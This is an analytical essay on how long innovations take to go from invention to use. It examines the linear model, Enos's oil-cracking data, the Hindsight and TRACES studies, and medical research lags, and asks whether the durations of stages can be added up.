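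The fourth and fifth generations contradict the timing claim. If production engineers start on the factory while designers are still working on the product, the stage durations add up to more than the actual lag, as they did for the chemist's discovery.

The scheme oversimplifies the history. It describes what leading companies did, or thought they should do, and most projects may have been different. Integration has not advanced steadily either. Works in Progress notes that the great corporate laboratories of the early twentieth century already combined basic research and product development. Those laboratories have since declined, and science and invention are now more separate than they were. A forecaster therefore can't assume that stages overlap more today just because later models show more overlap.

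Parallel work doesn't always save time. Kline and Rosenberg say that companies can shorten a project by developing a product and setting up its production at the same time, but that this is risky while the final design is uncertain. If the design changes after a company has ordered its machine tools, it may have to redo some of the work. Such rework, which happens when a later stage exposes a fault or a changed need, can use up the time that the overlap saved.

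Kline and Rosenberg also describe a problem that affects even strictly sequential projects. Innovators solve one problem, find another behind it, and then another behind that, like a climber who reaches an apparent summit and sees more mountain beyond. Since innovators tend to be optimists, they underestimate how many problems remain and how long the project will take. Kline and Rosenberg therefore recommend only rough schedules for radical innovations. They think a tight timetable probably does harm, because it commits money and people to early ideas that often turn out to be wrong.

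How much work has to be redone depends on how well people understand the underlying science. When theory gives accurate predictions, as in classical mechanics, engineers can calculate much of a design before building it. Otherwise they have to build, test, redesign and test again. Kline and Rosenberg's examples from the 1980s are jet engine combustion chambers, new alloys and new drugs. Stage durations from a field with good predictive theory are therefore a poor guide to durations in a field without it, even if both fields go through the same stages.

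Research and development also continue after the first sale. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg cites surveys that put the share of research and development spending that goes to improving existing products at about 80 percent. This is a share of money, not time, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the research stage ends before production begins. After CAT and MRI scanners were introduced, doctors needed much more research before they could reliably interpret the images. Beta blockers were first used to treat two heart conditions. By the mid-1990s, doctors were using them for more than twenty conditions, many of which researchers had identified only after the launch.

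### The defense of the linear model

In the 2008 version of their essay, Balconi and colleagues wondered why people were so hostile to an idea that everyone already agreed was false. In the published version, *In Defense of the Linear Model*, Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo (2010) defend the model more fully. They accept that some criticisms are well grounded but argue that many others depend on loose interpretations and unwarranted assumptions, so they first describe the model in full to separate it from the caricature. They say that many of the main objections do not destroy the model, because a refined version can easily accommodate them.

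They also argue that the linear model is neutral about policy, and that people have to add other assumptions to get a recommendation from it. This seems right. Even if research always came first, it wouldn't follow that the government should pay for it, since companies or other countries might. That conclusion needs a further argument, such as Kratsios and Vought's about the work that companies neglect. Rosenberg's record also supports them. He and Mowery criticized the demand studies partly because they feared governments would use the studies to cut public funding for basic research, which counts against Oliveira's reading of the attack on the linear model as a weapon against that funding.

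A refined version of the linear model deserves serious consideration. In it, innovations could start from a design or a customer's complaint as well as from research, people could use existing knowledge before looking for new knowledge, and later steps could feed back into earlier ones. This version would resemble the chain-linked model, which also has a sequence at its center, and would explain how innovation works almost as well.

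The linear model would be much less useful for estimating how long innovation takes, because some of these repairs remove the assumption that lets a forecaster add up the lengths of the stages. The table sorts the criticisms by which claim they weaken.

| Criticism | Effect on the causal claim | Effect on the timing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Most innovations start from a design | Strong | None, since later stages can still wait their turn |
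| People use stored knowledge before new research | Weakens it to dependence on past research | Research may not be a stage of the project at all |
| Demand starts most innovations | Strong if true, but the evidence is disputed | None |
| Products and instruments support science | Shows that influence runs both ways | Small, though research may have to wait for an instrument |
| Research can seek understanding and use together | Moderate | Strong only where one project does both at once |
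| Later steps send work back | Moderate, since later steps also shape the design | Strong, because a finished stage can reopen |
| Companies run steps in parallel | None | Strong, because the stages overlap |

Most of the argument about push and pull, and about Bush and public money, belongs to the middle column. The objections that cast doubt on adding up stages are feedback and parallel work, and a defender who includes them in a refined model gives up the strict form of the timing claim. This doesn't count against Balconi and colleagues, who were defending an account of innovation, not a method of forecasting.

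The linear model is most likely to hold in industries that grew out of new science. Kline and Rosenberg concede the cases of semiconductors and lasers. Christopher Freeman, a founder of innovation studies, suggested in 1996 that parts of the "much derided linear model" might yet be needed for the innovations that environmental problems require. The laser closely followed the linear order. Rosenberg notes that Einstein had worked out the pure science behind it in 1916, some 45 years before the technology. But nobody was developing a laser for most of those 45 years, so they can't be counted as a development stage. Once the laser existed, Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first declined to patent it because they saw no use for light in telephone communication. It became important there only in combination with fiber optics, which had to improve separately.

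So even where science did come first, the durations of the stages may not add up to the lag. They are more likely to do so where something enforces the order of the stages. Kline and Rosenberg mention that some new drugs, such as contraceptives, had to undergo 15 years of tests. If a company may not sell the drug until the results are in, the tests act as a gate, meaning a rule or physical dependency that prevents one stage from starting until another has delivered a result. All 15 years then count toward the lag. But a gate holds up only the stage that requires the result, and the company can build its factory while the tests are running.

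Measuring how often stages overlapped would require dating their beginnings and ends, which may be difficult. Chidamber and Kon cite a 1972 study by John Langrish and colleagues of British firms that had won the Queen's Award for innovation. The researchers gave one another the same sets of facts and asked what the origin of each innovation was. Their answers differed, and they concluded that the time lag between a discovery and its use was a "hazy" concept.

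## When does an innovation lag begin and end?

To measure an innovation lag, a researcher has to choose a starting event and an ending event, and either choice can change the result by decades. If a forecaster then divides the lag into stages, their total length depends on both choices.

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, measured the innovation lag for nine processes that crack oil, which splits its large, heavy molecules into smaller ones that burn well in a car engine. He published his dates together with his doubts about them.

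### Nine ways to make gasoline

For each process, Enos picked the one or two inventions that first revealed the general idea and counted the years until the first commercial plant started up. He warned that it is difficult, if not impossible, to trace an innovation to a single source. Some innovations combine several inventions, and an invention may itself originate in earlier work. He called his selection "quite arbitrary" and the accuracy of the data questionable.

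The Burton process, the first of the nine, went into use at Standard Oil of Indiana in 1913. In 1889 two British chemists, J. Dewar and B. Redwood, had patented a way of cracking oil under pressure, which produces gasoline, whereas cracking at ordinary pressure produces kerosene. Around 1910 William Burton, a refinery manager at the company, and an assistant worked out which part of the crude oil to crack and designed the equipment. The lag is 24 years if we credit the chemists with the invention and three if we credit Burton. Enos listed both. He could have gone back further, since people had noticed cracking in the 1850s and from 1860 refiners used it to make kerosene.

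Both dates are reasonable, depending on what the lag is meant to measure. The three years are the time a company took to build a plant once it had a design. The 24 years also include a long period when few people wanted the product. Kline and Rosenberg point out that petroleum was a source of light in the late nineteenth century and became an important source of power only with the internal-combustion engine. Hardly anyone owned a car in the 1890s, so faster development then would have produced gasoline before there was much demand for it.

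Some of the other start dates are stranger. Standard Oil of New Jersey introduced its Tube and Tank process in 1922, and Enos started the lag in 1909, when an independent chemist, Carleton Ellis, applied for patents. But the company bought Ellis's patents to protect a process that was already well advanced. The 13-year lag may therefore start with an idea that contributed little to the engineering.

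The innovation lag for the Fluid process of 1942 has at least three possible starting dates. W. W. Odell, a consultant, applied for a patent on a fluidized bed of powdered catalyst in 1929. A second application, in 1936, covered its use in cracking, and most of the development work took place from 1938 to 1942. Enos counted from 1929 and got a lag of 13 years. Counting from 1936 gives six years, and counting from 1938 gives four.

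Enos's averages also need correcting. His table has eleven intervals for nine processes because it includes two inventions each for the Burton and Dubbs processes. He printed a mean of 11.0 years for the eleven intervals, but the rows of his table give 10.5. For the nine processes he printed 12.8 years, probably because he added up all eleven intervals and divided by nine. The correct mean is 12.1 years if we credit the earlier invention in both doubtful cases and 8.7 if we credit the later one, so the choice of inventions changes the average by more than three years. The lags also varied more than Enos reported. Their standard deviation is about six years for the eleven intervals, where he printed 4.6.

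### Thirty-five more products

Enos also collected lags for 35 other products and processes, from the spinning jenny to nylon. For these, he defined the invention as the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form, and the innovation as its first commercial application or sale. Freon refrigerants had the shortest lag, at one year, and the fluorescent lamp had the longest, at 79 years.

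The mean lag is 13.6 years, but the median is eight, and 27 of the 35 products had shorter lags than the mean. The fluorescent lamp, the gyrocompass (56 years) and the cotton picker (53) account for almost two-fifths of all the years in the table. Without those three, the mean falls to nine years.

The choice of inventor accounts for much of the length of the longest lags. Enos dated the fluorescent lamp from work by Becquerel in 1859, when no city had a public electricity supply to run one. He credited the wireless telegraph to Heinrich Hertz, a physicist who demonstrated radio waves but was not trying to build a telegraph. Neither man's work seems to have yielded a product in substantially its commercial form. Enos noticed that lags seemed shorter when inventors tried to bring their own inventions to market than when they merely revealed a general concept. The inventor's involvement may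 shorten the lag, but the difference may also result from the dating, because someone who reveals only a general concept has usually stopped further from a finished product.

Enos chose these products because their dates were easy to find, and he said the sample was certainly not comprehensive. Every entry is a success, since an invention that nobody used has no innovation date. *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, says that the overwhelming majority of inventions are ignored. Leaving out failures is fair if we only want to know how long successes take, but a list of successes also leaves out inventions that will be used later. Someone compiling Enos's table in 1937 would have omitted the fluorescent lamp, then 78 years old, and the cotton picker, then 48. Average lags calculated from completed innovations are therefore probably too short, especially for recent inventions.

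Other authors have dated some of the same products differently. Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, gives crease-resistant fabric a lag of three years, from 1929 to 1932, while Enos gives it 14, from 1918 to 1932. Both drew on the same book of case histories, *The Sources of Invention*, so better access to the facts doesn't explain the difference. Bias doesn't explain Klein's shorter lag here either, because he was Monsanto's director of licensing and was arguing for long patent protection, which a long lag would have supported.

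### When is an innovation finished?

For xerography, the process behind the photocopier, it is hard to decide when the lag ended. Enos counted 13 years, from Chester Carlson's invention in 1937 to the first commercial use in 1950. Klein reprints figures from the research organization Battelle that also start in 1937 but run to 1959, a lag of 22 years. Klein preferred to end the lag when a product's annual income covers its annual expenses. On one account he cites, Carlson began work in 1934 and xerography broke even between 1955 and 1957. Customers were then using it to make lithographic plates, and the office copier that Carlson had wanted took about another five years.

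The end date of a lag can depend on a single word in the definition of innovation. Enos ended the lag at the first commercial use, whether or not it made money. In the OECD's *The Conditions for Success in Technological Innovation*, Keith Pavitt defined innovation as bringing an invention to its first *successful* commercial use. Pavitt also admitted that separating invention from innovation and diffusion is partly artificial, because invention continues throughout a technology's life. Large-scale production, for example, may require new inventions.

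Enos dealt with this by dividing technological progress into two phases. The alpha phase covers the invention, its development in the laboratory and pilot plant, and its installation in the first commercial plant. The beta phase is the improvement that follows, as companies build larger units, borrow advances from other industries and learn to run the equipment better. He then compared how much labor, fuel, raw material and capital each process needed to make enough gasoline for a fixed amount of transport. The table restates his figures with the first Burton plant set to 100.

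| Process and date | Labor | Fuel | Raw material | Capital (current dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, first plant, 1913 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Burton, after improvement, 1922 | 16 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
| Tube and Tank, first plant, 1922 | 22 | 44 | 65 | 53 |
| Tube and Tank, after improvement, 1938 | 8 | 31 | 38 | 29 |
| Houdry, first plant, 1938 | 8 | 10 | 48 | 41 |

In the nine years after the Burton process was first used commercially, refiners cut its labor needs by about 18 percent a year, its fuel by 7 percent, its raw material by 5 percent and its capital by 3 percent. Switching to a new process achieved less, at least at first. The first Tube and Tank plant needed more labor and slightly more raw material than an improved Burton plant. The first plant to use the Houdry process, which introduced catalysts, saved a lot of fuel and made better gasoline, but it needed more raw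 material and capital than the mature process it replaced. Enos concluded that the beta phase matters as much economically as the alpha phase.

First commercial use is therefore a poor marker of maturity. The Burton process matured in 1922, which was 33 years after the chemists' patent and 12 years after Burton's design. The lags to first use are 24 and 3 years, so there are four defensible figures for the same process.

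An innovation can change substantially soon after its first sale. Kline and Rosenberg recall that Britain introduced a commercial jet, the Comet I, in the early 1950s, before the United States had one. American aircraft quickly won the competition because their designers could use substantial improvements that arrived shortly after the Comet. In electric power, Kline and Rosenberg find no sudden major change in the twentieth century, but slow improvements gave the industry one of the highest rates of productivity growth. The date electric power was first used is therefore almost no help in determining when it became cheap.

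Still, historians can usually find the date of first use, while maturity has no obvious date. Enos ended the beta phase of one process when the next one came into use. By that rule, a technology that nobody replaces never matures. His dates are also not quite consistent, since he put the first commercial operation of the Houdry process in 1936 in one table and the end of its alpha phase in 1938 in another.

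### Hindsight and TRACES

The choice of start date also explains much of a dispute about basic research. In the 1960s, two American agencies traced innovations back to their sources and reached opposite conclusions.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the final results of a US Department of Defense study. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for technology that had not been in each system's predecessor, then interviewed one person after another until they reached whoever had the original idea. They counted "events", in which somebody had a novel idea and tested it. They documented 710, perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

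The teams classified 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Undirected science is research outside any program with a practical mission. Chalmers Sherwin, the defense official who oversaw the project, and his colleagues put its share at only 0.3 percent in the first interim report.

The other study was *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which the National Science Foundation produced with the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. The researchers charted the main events behind five important innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them). They sorted these events into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. They concluded that all five innovations originated in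 nonmission research.

The Hindsight teams did not look far enough back to find many such origins. If the predecessor contained a cruder version of a technology, they traced that technology only as far back as the predecessor's development, generally after 1945. Otherwise they stopped at about 1945, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. Development of the Hound Dog missile, one of the 20 systems, began in 1956. Under these rules, the technology behind it could be at most about 11 years old by then, and the science about 21. The teams found that some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, but research that slow had little chance of being counted.

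The same cut-off would have excluded much of what the TRACES researchers were looking for. Battelle dates the conception of magnetic ferrites to 1933, too early even for the exception for science. Physicists also built the first electron microscopes in the 1930s. Battelle dates the video recorder to 1950 and the contraceptive to 1951, so Hindsight's rules would have included those two inventions but excluded any research before the cut-off that led to them.

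Sherwin and colleagues recognized the problem. They noted that even highly applied research often took five to ten years to reach use in a weapon, so it was not surprising that undirected science rarely did so within 20. They did not question its value over 50 years or more. In the final report, they also acknowledged that engineers' uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in these systems would far outnumber the recent events. That comparison isn't quite fair, because one law can have thousands of uses, but it suggests that looking further back could have reversed the result for the same weapons.

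The period covered is probably the biggest reason for the disagreement, but there are others. Project Hindsight gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a technique for welding aluminum. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, defended this by pointing out that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer if the other components were still bulky. The two studies also used different categories: the Hindsight teams counted the development of a new material as technology, while the TRACES researchers sorted research by its mission. Making a new material out of curiosity might have counted as technology in Hindsight and nonmission research in TRACES. To separate these effects, someone would have to apply one set of categories to the same innovations over both periods.

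For directed basic research, which aimed at a specific problem, Hindsight found a median lag of nine years between the scientific event and its use in a weapon's design. The real median was probably longer, since the cut-off excluded the slowest cases. The figure also leaves out the years between the design and the weapon's entry into service.

Lags are also hard to measure for the weapons because most of them had no single invention to start from. Minuteman II required some 50 technological advances over Minuteman I, and about 60 percent of the events that the team identified for it occurred after development had begun. In their 1967 article *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson attributed improvements in weapons largely to the combined effect of many innovations, only a tenth of which existed when engineers designed the earlier system 10 to 20 years before. The lag for such a weapon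 may be decades if we date it from the oldest new component, but it is shorter than the development program if we date it from the newest.

### Clocks that start later

Many of the shortest published lags begin when an organization decides to start a project. *Productivity of Defense RDT&E* (Trozzo, 1971), a study of military research and development, reports that industrial projects usually took less than five or six years from inception to completion. It also cites Edwin Mansfield's lead times for weapons, measured from the preparation of requirements to the first production models, which range from 4.3 years for a recoilless rifle or a medium tank to 7.3 years for a fighter aircraft. Requirements are written only after someone wants the weapon, so these figures exclude any earlier period when the underlying ideas existed but had no customer.

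In Trozzo's own analysis, which starts from funding, the number of aircraft or missiles that became operational in a given year depended on how much the department had committed to developing them in that year and the previous three. Trozzo added that older research still mattered but was harder to trace to a particular weapon.

At the other extreme, *Time for a Change* cites Gerhard Mensch's 1975 analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which the typical span from invention to innovation was about 15 to 40 years. Klein's figures fall in between. Seven Monsanto projects, including a stadium surface and an acrylic fiber, took an average of 12 years from first conception to commercial success, and Battelle's nine innovations averaged 18 years.

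| What the researchers timed | Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, in Mansfield's figures | Preparation of requirements | First production models | 4.3 to 7.3 |
| Directed basic research in Hindsight | Scientific event | Use in a weapon's design | Median 9 |
| Enos's 35 products | Conception in roughly commercial form | First commercial application or sale | Median 8, mean 13.6 |
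| Seven Monsanto projects | First conception | Commercial success | Mean 12 |
| Battelle's nine innovations | First conception | First realization | Mean 18 |
| Mensch's major innovations | Invention | Innovation | Typically 15 to 40 |

The table does not show that armies innovate faster than companies. Standard Oil of Indiana took three years to go from Burton's design to a working plant, which is quicker than any weapon on Mansfield's list. The Burton process looks slow only when the lag is measured from the chemists' patent in 1889. Before applying any of these averages to a new technology, a forecaster has to find the event in its history that matches the starting event in the study. Burton's three years are the better comparison if engineers already have a workable design, while the 24 years from the patent are closer if there is only a patent on the basic effect. In that case, much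 of the time may pass before there is a market.

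## Can the time in between be divided into stages?

Researchers have tried hardest to divide innovation lags into stages in medicine, where regulators, funders and journals leave dated records. The best-known result is a single estimate that medical research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. *Cardiovascular Diseases in the Digital Health Era* repeats the figure without qualification. *Transforming the practice of medicine through team science* also repeats it, but warns that the lag is probably longer when measured from basic research to health benefits.

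The length of the lag matters to people who pay for research. The same article cites a British estimate that the health gains from cardiovascular research gave a return of 9 percent, assuming a lag of 17 years. With a lag of 10 years, the return would be 13 percent.

### Three estimates of 17 years

In 2011 Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed the evidence on lags in health research. They found 23 papers that quantified the lags, but few of the figures were comparable. Three of the estimates were 17 years, though each measured something different. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues later extended the review to commercial drug development in *Literature review on time lags in areas relevant to the private sector* (2015).

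Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to its use in practice. Grant and two other researchers traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. Three of the advances took 17 years, artificial surfactant took 13, and intravenous feeding took 21. Wratschko gave a range for the time from a drug's discovery to its commercialization, with a maximum of 17 years and an average of 12.

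The three numbers match, but they measure different things, so their agreement doesn't confirm any of them. Morris and her colleagues suspected that citation indexes, records and people's memories don't go back far enough to capture the longest lags, which would lower different averages to a similar limit. The match could also be a coincidence.

Balas and Boren's figure is the most relevant to forecasting because they got it by adding up average delays from separate studies of separate phases. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and her colleagues calculated that this range puts the total anywhere between 17 and 23 years. Even with a better estimate for that phase, the sum would combine the delay for one group of papers with the delay for a different group of treatments, and possibly no treatment ever followed that path.

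Some treatments come into use before there is evidence for them. One of the reviewed studies compared the evidence on heart attack treatments with what experts recommended. Drugs that dissolve clots became a standard recommendation six years after the accumulated evidence supported them. But doctors widely used another drug, lidocaine, as a preventive treatment for 25 years without evidence that it worked, so it has no lag from evidence to use.

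Morris and her colleagues nevertheless arranged the studies along a line from basic research through clinical research to patient benefit. They granted that the real process is messy and iterative, and referred readers to Balconi and colleagues on the argument over the linear model. They kept the line because the same steps appear throughout the literature and they needed a common scale for each study's start and end. *A protocol for retrospective translational science case studies of health interventions* also says that the process is not linear, but that researchers typically work with distinct phases such as preclinical and clinical research.

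This is a reasonable compromise, because placing two studies on the same scale requires only agreeing on the names of the steps, not accepting the timing claim.

### Markers

Trochim and three colleagues proposed the process marker model, also published in 2011, to avoid arguments about where each phase starts and ends. Researchers choose events that have a date, such as the first study in humans, the start of a Phase II trial or a regulator's approval, and measure the time between any two of them. *Prioritising and incentivising productivity within indicator-based approaches to Research Impact Assessment* lists the model among several that provide interim measures, so that a research project can be held to goals it can reach before it ends.

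The intervals between successive markers in one history always add up to the total time from the first marker to the last. If a treatment's first human study began in 1990, its Phase II trial in 1994 and its sale in 2001, the intervals are four and seven years, and the total is eleven. This holds even if the first human study continued until 1996, because the first interval ends and the second begins when the Phase II trial starts.

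The drawback is that an interval no longer corresponds to one kind of work. The seven years from 1994 to 2001 might include two trials, a patent dispute and a year without any work.

The model also proved hard to apply. In *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015), Hanney and colleagues set out to use it for case studies of drugs, psychological therapies and public health measures. Collecting dates for all the suggested markers would have taken far too long. The model seemed designed for one key study at each step, which suits a drug better than a therapy that many small teams have tested over many years. Trochim and colleagues had acknowledged feedback loops, but their diagram still implied steady movement from research to benefit.

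### Overlapping tracks

Hanney and colleagues replaced the single line with a matrix of parallel tracks, including discovery research, the phases of human research, research reviews, policy and clinical practice. They preferred the word "track" because it doesn't suggest that work moves automatically in one direction. Discovery research can begin before anyone is considering a particular treatment and continue after doctors are using it. If work on a later track stalls, researchers may have to return to an earlier one.

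They began with nearly 200 possible markers and cut them to 11, looking for events that had a clear date, mattered to the lag and were possible to find in available records. Six concern research:

- the start of a key study
- the start of its data collection
- its main publication
- patents
- a key review of early research
- a systematic review of trials

The other five are British regulatory approval, first routine use in British patients, a national policy or guideline, a decision to pay for the treatment, and adoption as standard practice.

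The time spent on each track was measured from the start of work on that track to the start of work on the next. This gives the gap between the starts of two stages, not how long either stage lasted. Screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms illustrates the difference.

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen. If it bursts, the patient often dies before reaching a hospital, but ultrasound can find it earlier, when surgeons may still be able to repair it. In 1983 Silverio Cabellon, a doctor at an American army hospital, and his colleagues used ultrasound to screen 73 patients with diseased arteries. In 1984 a team in Chichester, England, started a larger study of people in the community, without a control group. That study ran until 1991, but in 1989 the same team began a randomized trial, in which chance decided who was offered screening. Hanney and colleagues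 therefore counted the community study as five years rather than seven.

The team could start early because it didn't need the complete results. By 1988 it had published a short account showing that it could carry out the screening. This seems to have mattered more for planning the trial than the six-year findings did.

The first research review that Hanney and colleagues found appeared in 2003, 14 years after the randomized trial began. The government announced a national screening program in 2008 and launched it in 2009. The lag from Cabellon's study to the program was 26 years, which is the sum of the intervals between the starts of successive stages.

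The durations don't add up to the time that passed. The community study lasted seven years. Randomized research on screening lasted 23 years, from 1989 until a second, much larger randomized trial published its last follow-up in 2012. That was three years after the program had started. With these two durations and the other intervals unchanged, the sum is 37 years, 11 more than actually passed.

### What the seven case studies found

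Hanney and colleagues completed seven case studies. They measured the time from "discovery", the point at which someone had defined a treatment and selected it for testing, to the start of a national effort to introduce the treatment in Britain. They acknowledged that any start date is somewhat arbitrary. The table gives their results in years. Smoking has three rows because they timed three policies.

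| Case | Discovery to human research | Then to Phase II | Then to Phase III | Then to first review | Then to policy | Then to implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine (blood pressure) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine (schizophrenia) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Aneurysm screening | 0 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Passive smoking, to bans in public places | 14 | – | – | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
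| Smoking, to ban on television advertising | 12 | – | – | 6 | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| Smoking, to widespread advertising ban | 12 | – | – | 6 | 30 | 6 | 54 |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy, depression | 15 | – | – | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy, schizophrenia | 17 | – | – | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Early intervention, schizophrenia | 6 | – | – | After implementation | 7 | 5 | 18 |

Every row adds up to its total because each interval ends where the next one starts. The rows would add up even if every stage had continued for decades after the next began, so this doesn't support the timing claim.

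The last row, early intervention, has no review stage. Early intervention means giving specialized care soon after schizophrenia appears. The government adopted it as policy before anyone had published a research review, and the reviews came after the services had started. A forecaster calculating the typical length of the review stage would have to leave this case out, which would hide that the stage wasn't necessary.

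The 20-year lag for olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, runs from 1982, when the American company Eli Lilly first made it, to 2002, when Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) recommended it as one of the first drugs to try for schizophrenia. But Lilly had been selling it in Britain since October 1996, so the lag to first use is 14 years. The final six years belong to diffusion, although the table labels most of them as a step toward a policy. NICE did not exist until 1999, so it could not have recommended the drug before then.

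Research on olanzapine also continued after each later step began. Lilly started a large Phase III trial in June 1993, while two trials that the case study places in Phase II ran until August 1994. In the month the drug went on sale for schizophrenia, the company started another Phase III trial for mania in bipolar disorder, a use that European regulators approved in 2002. For almost six years, therefore, the drug was in routine use for one illness and in development for another.

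The later research on amlodipine changed how widely doctors were meant to use the drug. British guidelines at first listed it only as a third choice for high blood pressure. Then researchers stopped a large trial early because significantly more patients were dying in the group that received a different treatment. NICE brought forward its revision of the guidelines, and amlodipine became a first choice. This trial adds nothing to the lag in the table because the policy track had already started, but someone who wanted to know when amlodipine became a standard first treatment would need to count it.

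Seven cases are too few for reliable averages, as the researchers warned. They also chose cases partly because they expected to find records. The case studies are therefore better evidence that stages overlap and disappear than of how long a typical stage lasts.

### Working time and waiting time

Morris and her colleagues noted that each activity takes time either because the task requires effort or because something has to wait. A stage that lasts ten years may therefore include ten years of work or only two years of work and eight of waiting, and dates alone are usually not enough to tell which.

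The second aneurysm trial shows that a single interval can include both work and waiting. The researchers applied to Britain's Medical Research Council for money in November 1993, before their first randomized trial had finished. The council asked for a revised plan, partly to make the trial larger and partly because another trial had yet to show whether surgery on small aneurysms did any good. The council agreed to the funding in April 1996, and the first patient joined in January 1997. Those three years included some redesign and a good deal of waiting, and they are part of the 14 years listed in the table for the step from Phase III to the first review.

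At least some of this time was useful. The revised trial enrolled about 67,800 men, and official documents later cited its quality as one reason for adopting screening. A quicker, smaller trial might not have convinced the government.

The researchers then recruited their patients in less than two and a half years but did not publish the first results until 2002. They had to follow the patients to see how many men died in each group, and neither more staff nor harder work could have shortened that period.

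Hanney and colleagues suggest that queues explain part of many lags. A project may wait for research money or for a regulator's attention. Nobody knew at the time which projects in the queue would succeed, although in hindsight it seems obvious that a treatment which proved effective should have gone first. More capacity can shorten a queue. For instance, British health services had too few trained therapists to offer cognitive behavioral therapy widely, and a national program paid to train more.

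Drugs can also face delays after a regulator approves them. The review by Hanney and colleagues cites an industry survey of 11 European countries in which the average time from approval to patient access ranged from 88 to 392 days. Officials were working on prices and reimbursement during this time, but for the company it was a wait, because the drug was already finished.

Synthetic rubber was delayed for a different reason. According to Kline and Rosenberg, scientists had largely completed the necessary basic research before the First World War, but natural rubber was so cheap between the wars that a synthetic substitute had little commercial prospect. The Second World War then cut off much of the supply of natural rubber, which raised its price and created a strategic crisis. Governments now had a military reason to pay for development, and production experience lowered the cost enough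 for synthetic rubber to keep a stable market in peacetime.

More than two decades passed between the basic research and the time the product became economically important, but most of that was a wait for natural rubber to become scarce or expensive. Someone dividing the lag into stages might label all of it "development" and wrongly conclude that turning the science of a new material into an industry takes over twenty years of work. More researchers might have shortened the lag by finding a cheaper process, but Kline and Rosenberg think it was right to neglect the technology while it was economically inferior.

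The distinction between work and waiting matters to anyone who expects work to go faster in future. Suppose a ten-year stage consists of four years of work followed by six years of waiting for a market. Doubling the speed of the work shortens the stage by two years, not five. If the work can be done during the wait, doubling its speed may save no time.

### A stage between development and diffusion

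Researchers can also add a stage by looking more closely at the boundary between two others. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae did this for household products in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (1999). They noticed that marketing scholars had studied how companies develop products and how sales grow once they take off, but had mostly ignored the years in between, which the paper calls incubation.

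They measured incubation time for 32 products sold in the United States, from the last patent filed before launch to the year noticeable sales began. The mean was 8.3 years and the median about seven. Electric knives had no incubation time, while dishwashers took 23 years, from 1889 to 1912. Dishwasher sales then took another 49 years to peak.

Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that incubation could count as part of diffusion, as a long period of very low sales. They separated the two partly out of tradition, because the standard mathematical model of diffusion starts once sales have reached a few percent of their peak or total, and partly because trade associations and research firms often don't record sales that small.

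The microwave oven shows how much the length of each stage depends on this choice. Kohli and colleagues give it ten years of incubation, from 1945 to 1955, but Raytheon had been selling ovens to restaurants since 1947. If diffusion begins with the first sale, eight of those ten years count as diffusion.

Incubation also includes both waiting and development that has continued past its supposed end. Kohli and colleagues list several possible causes of low sales, including further improvements to the product, a shortage of money, legally required tests and the need to organize suppliers and distributors. Buyers may also be waiting for a lower price or for another product, as people had little use for a video recorder without recorded tapes.

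Still, a stage with a somewhat arbitrary boundary can be useful. Kohli and colleagues predicted how many households would own each product in the first years after launch. Their average error was 33.1 percent when they used early sales, the type of product and its launch year, and 26.1 percent when they added the incubation time. All the products eventually succeeded, so the result doesn't help predict whether a slow product will ever take off.

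Products with long incubation also tended to take longer to reach peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68. This counts against assuming that each stage will last its typical length regardless of how long the others took. If a product has spent twenty years in incubation, a forecaster should probably expect its diffusion to be slow too.

### Which sums are valid

We can add the intervals in a single history if each begins at the event that ended the one before. The same is true of averages if every interval comes from the same set of products. The review by Hanney and colleagues cites a study of biopharmaceuticals by DiMasi and Grabowski, with averages of 19.5 months for Phase I, 29.3 for Phase II, 32.9 for Phase III and 16 for the regulator's decision. These add up to 97.7 months, which matches the study's total of 8.1 years.

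Such figures can show how much time passed between known events and whether one step has become faster. Measuring how much work a step needed also requires separating the time spent working from the time spent waiting.

Adding averages is less safe when they come from different sets of products, which can happen even within one paper. Kohli and colleagues report a mean incubation of 8.3 years and a mean of 19.6 years from launch to peak sales, which add up to 27.9 years. But four of the 32 products, including the personal computer and the cellular phone, had not yet peaked, so they are included only in the first average, which their long incubation times raise. For the 28 products with both figures, the mean total is 27.1 years.

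That error is small, but the sets can differ much more. Chandy and colleagues found that the time from patent to launch averaged 8.5 years for drugs against infections and 15 years for immunological drugs. Adding the early research time for one group to the time the other spent in later stages could give a total that fits neither group.

Adding up stage lengths also gives the wrong total when the stages leave a gap or overlap. Suppose a forecaster takes the length of development from a study that stops at the last patent, and the length of diffusion from one that starts at noticeable sales. For products like those in Kohli and colleagues' sample, the total leaves out an average of eight years. Adding an incubation stage to fill the gap counts some years twice if the diffusion time already starts at the first sale. Morris and her colleagues found a similar gap in medicine, where many studies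 stop when a guideline appears and leave out the time until doctors follow it.

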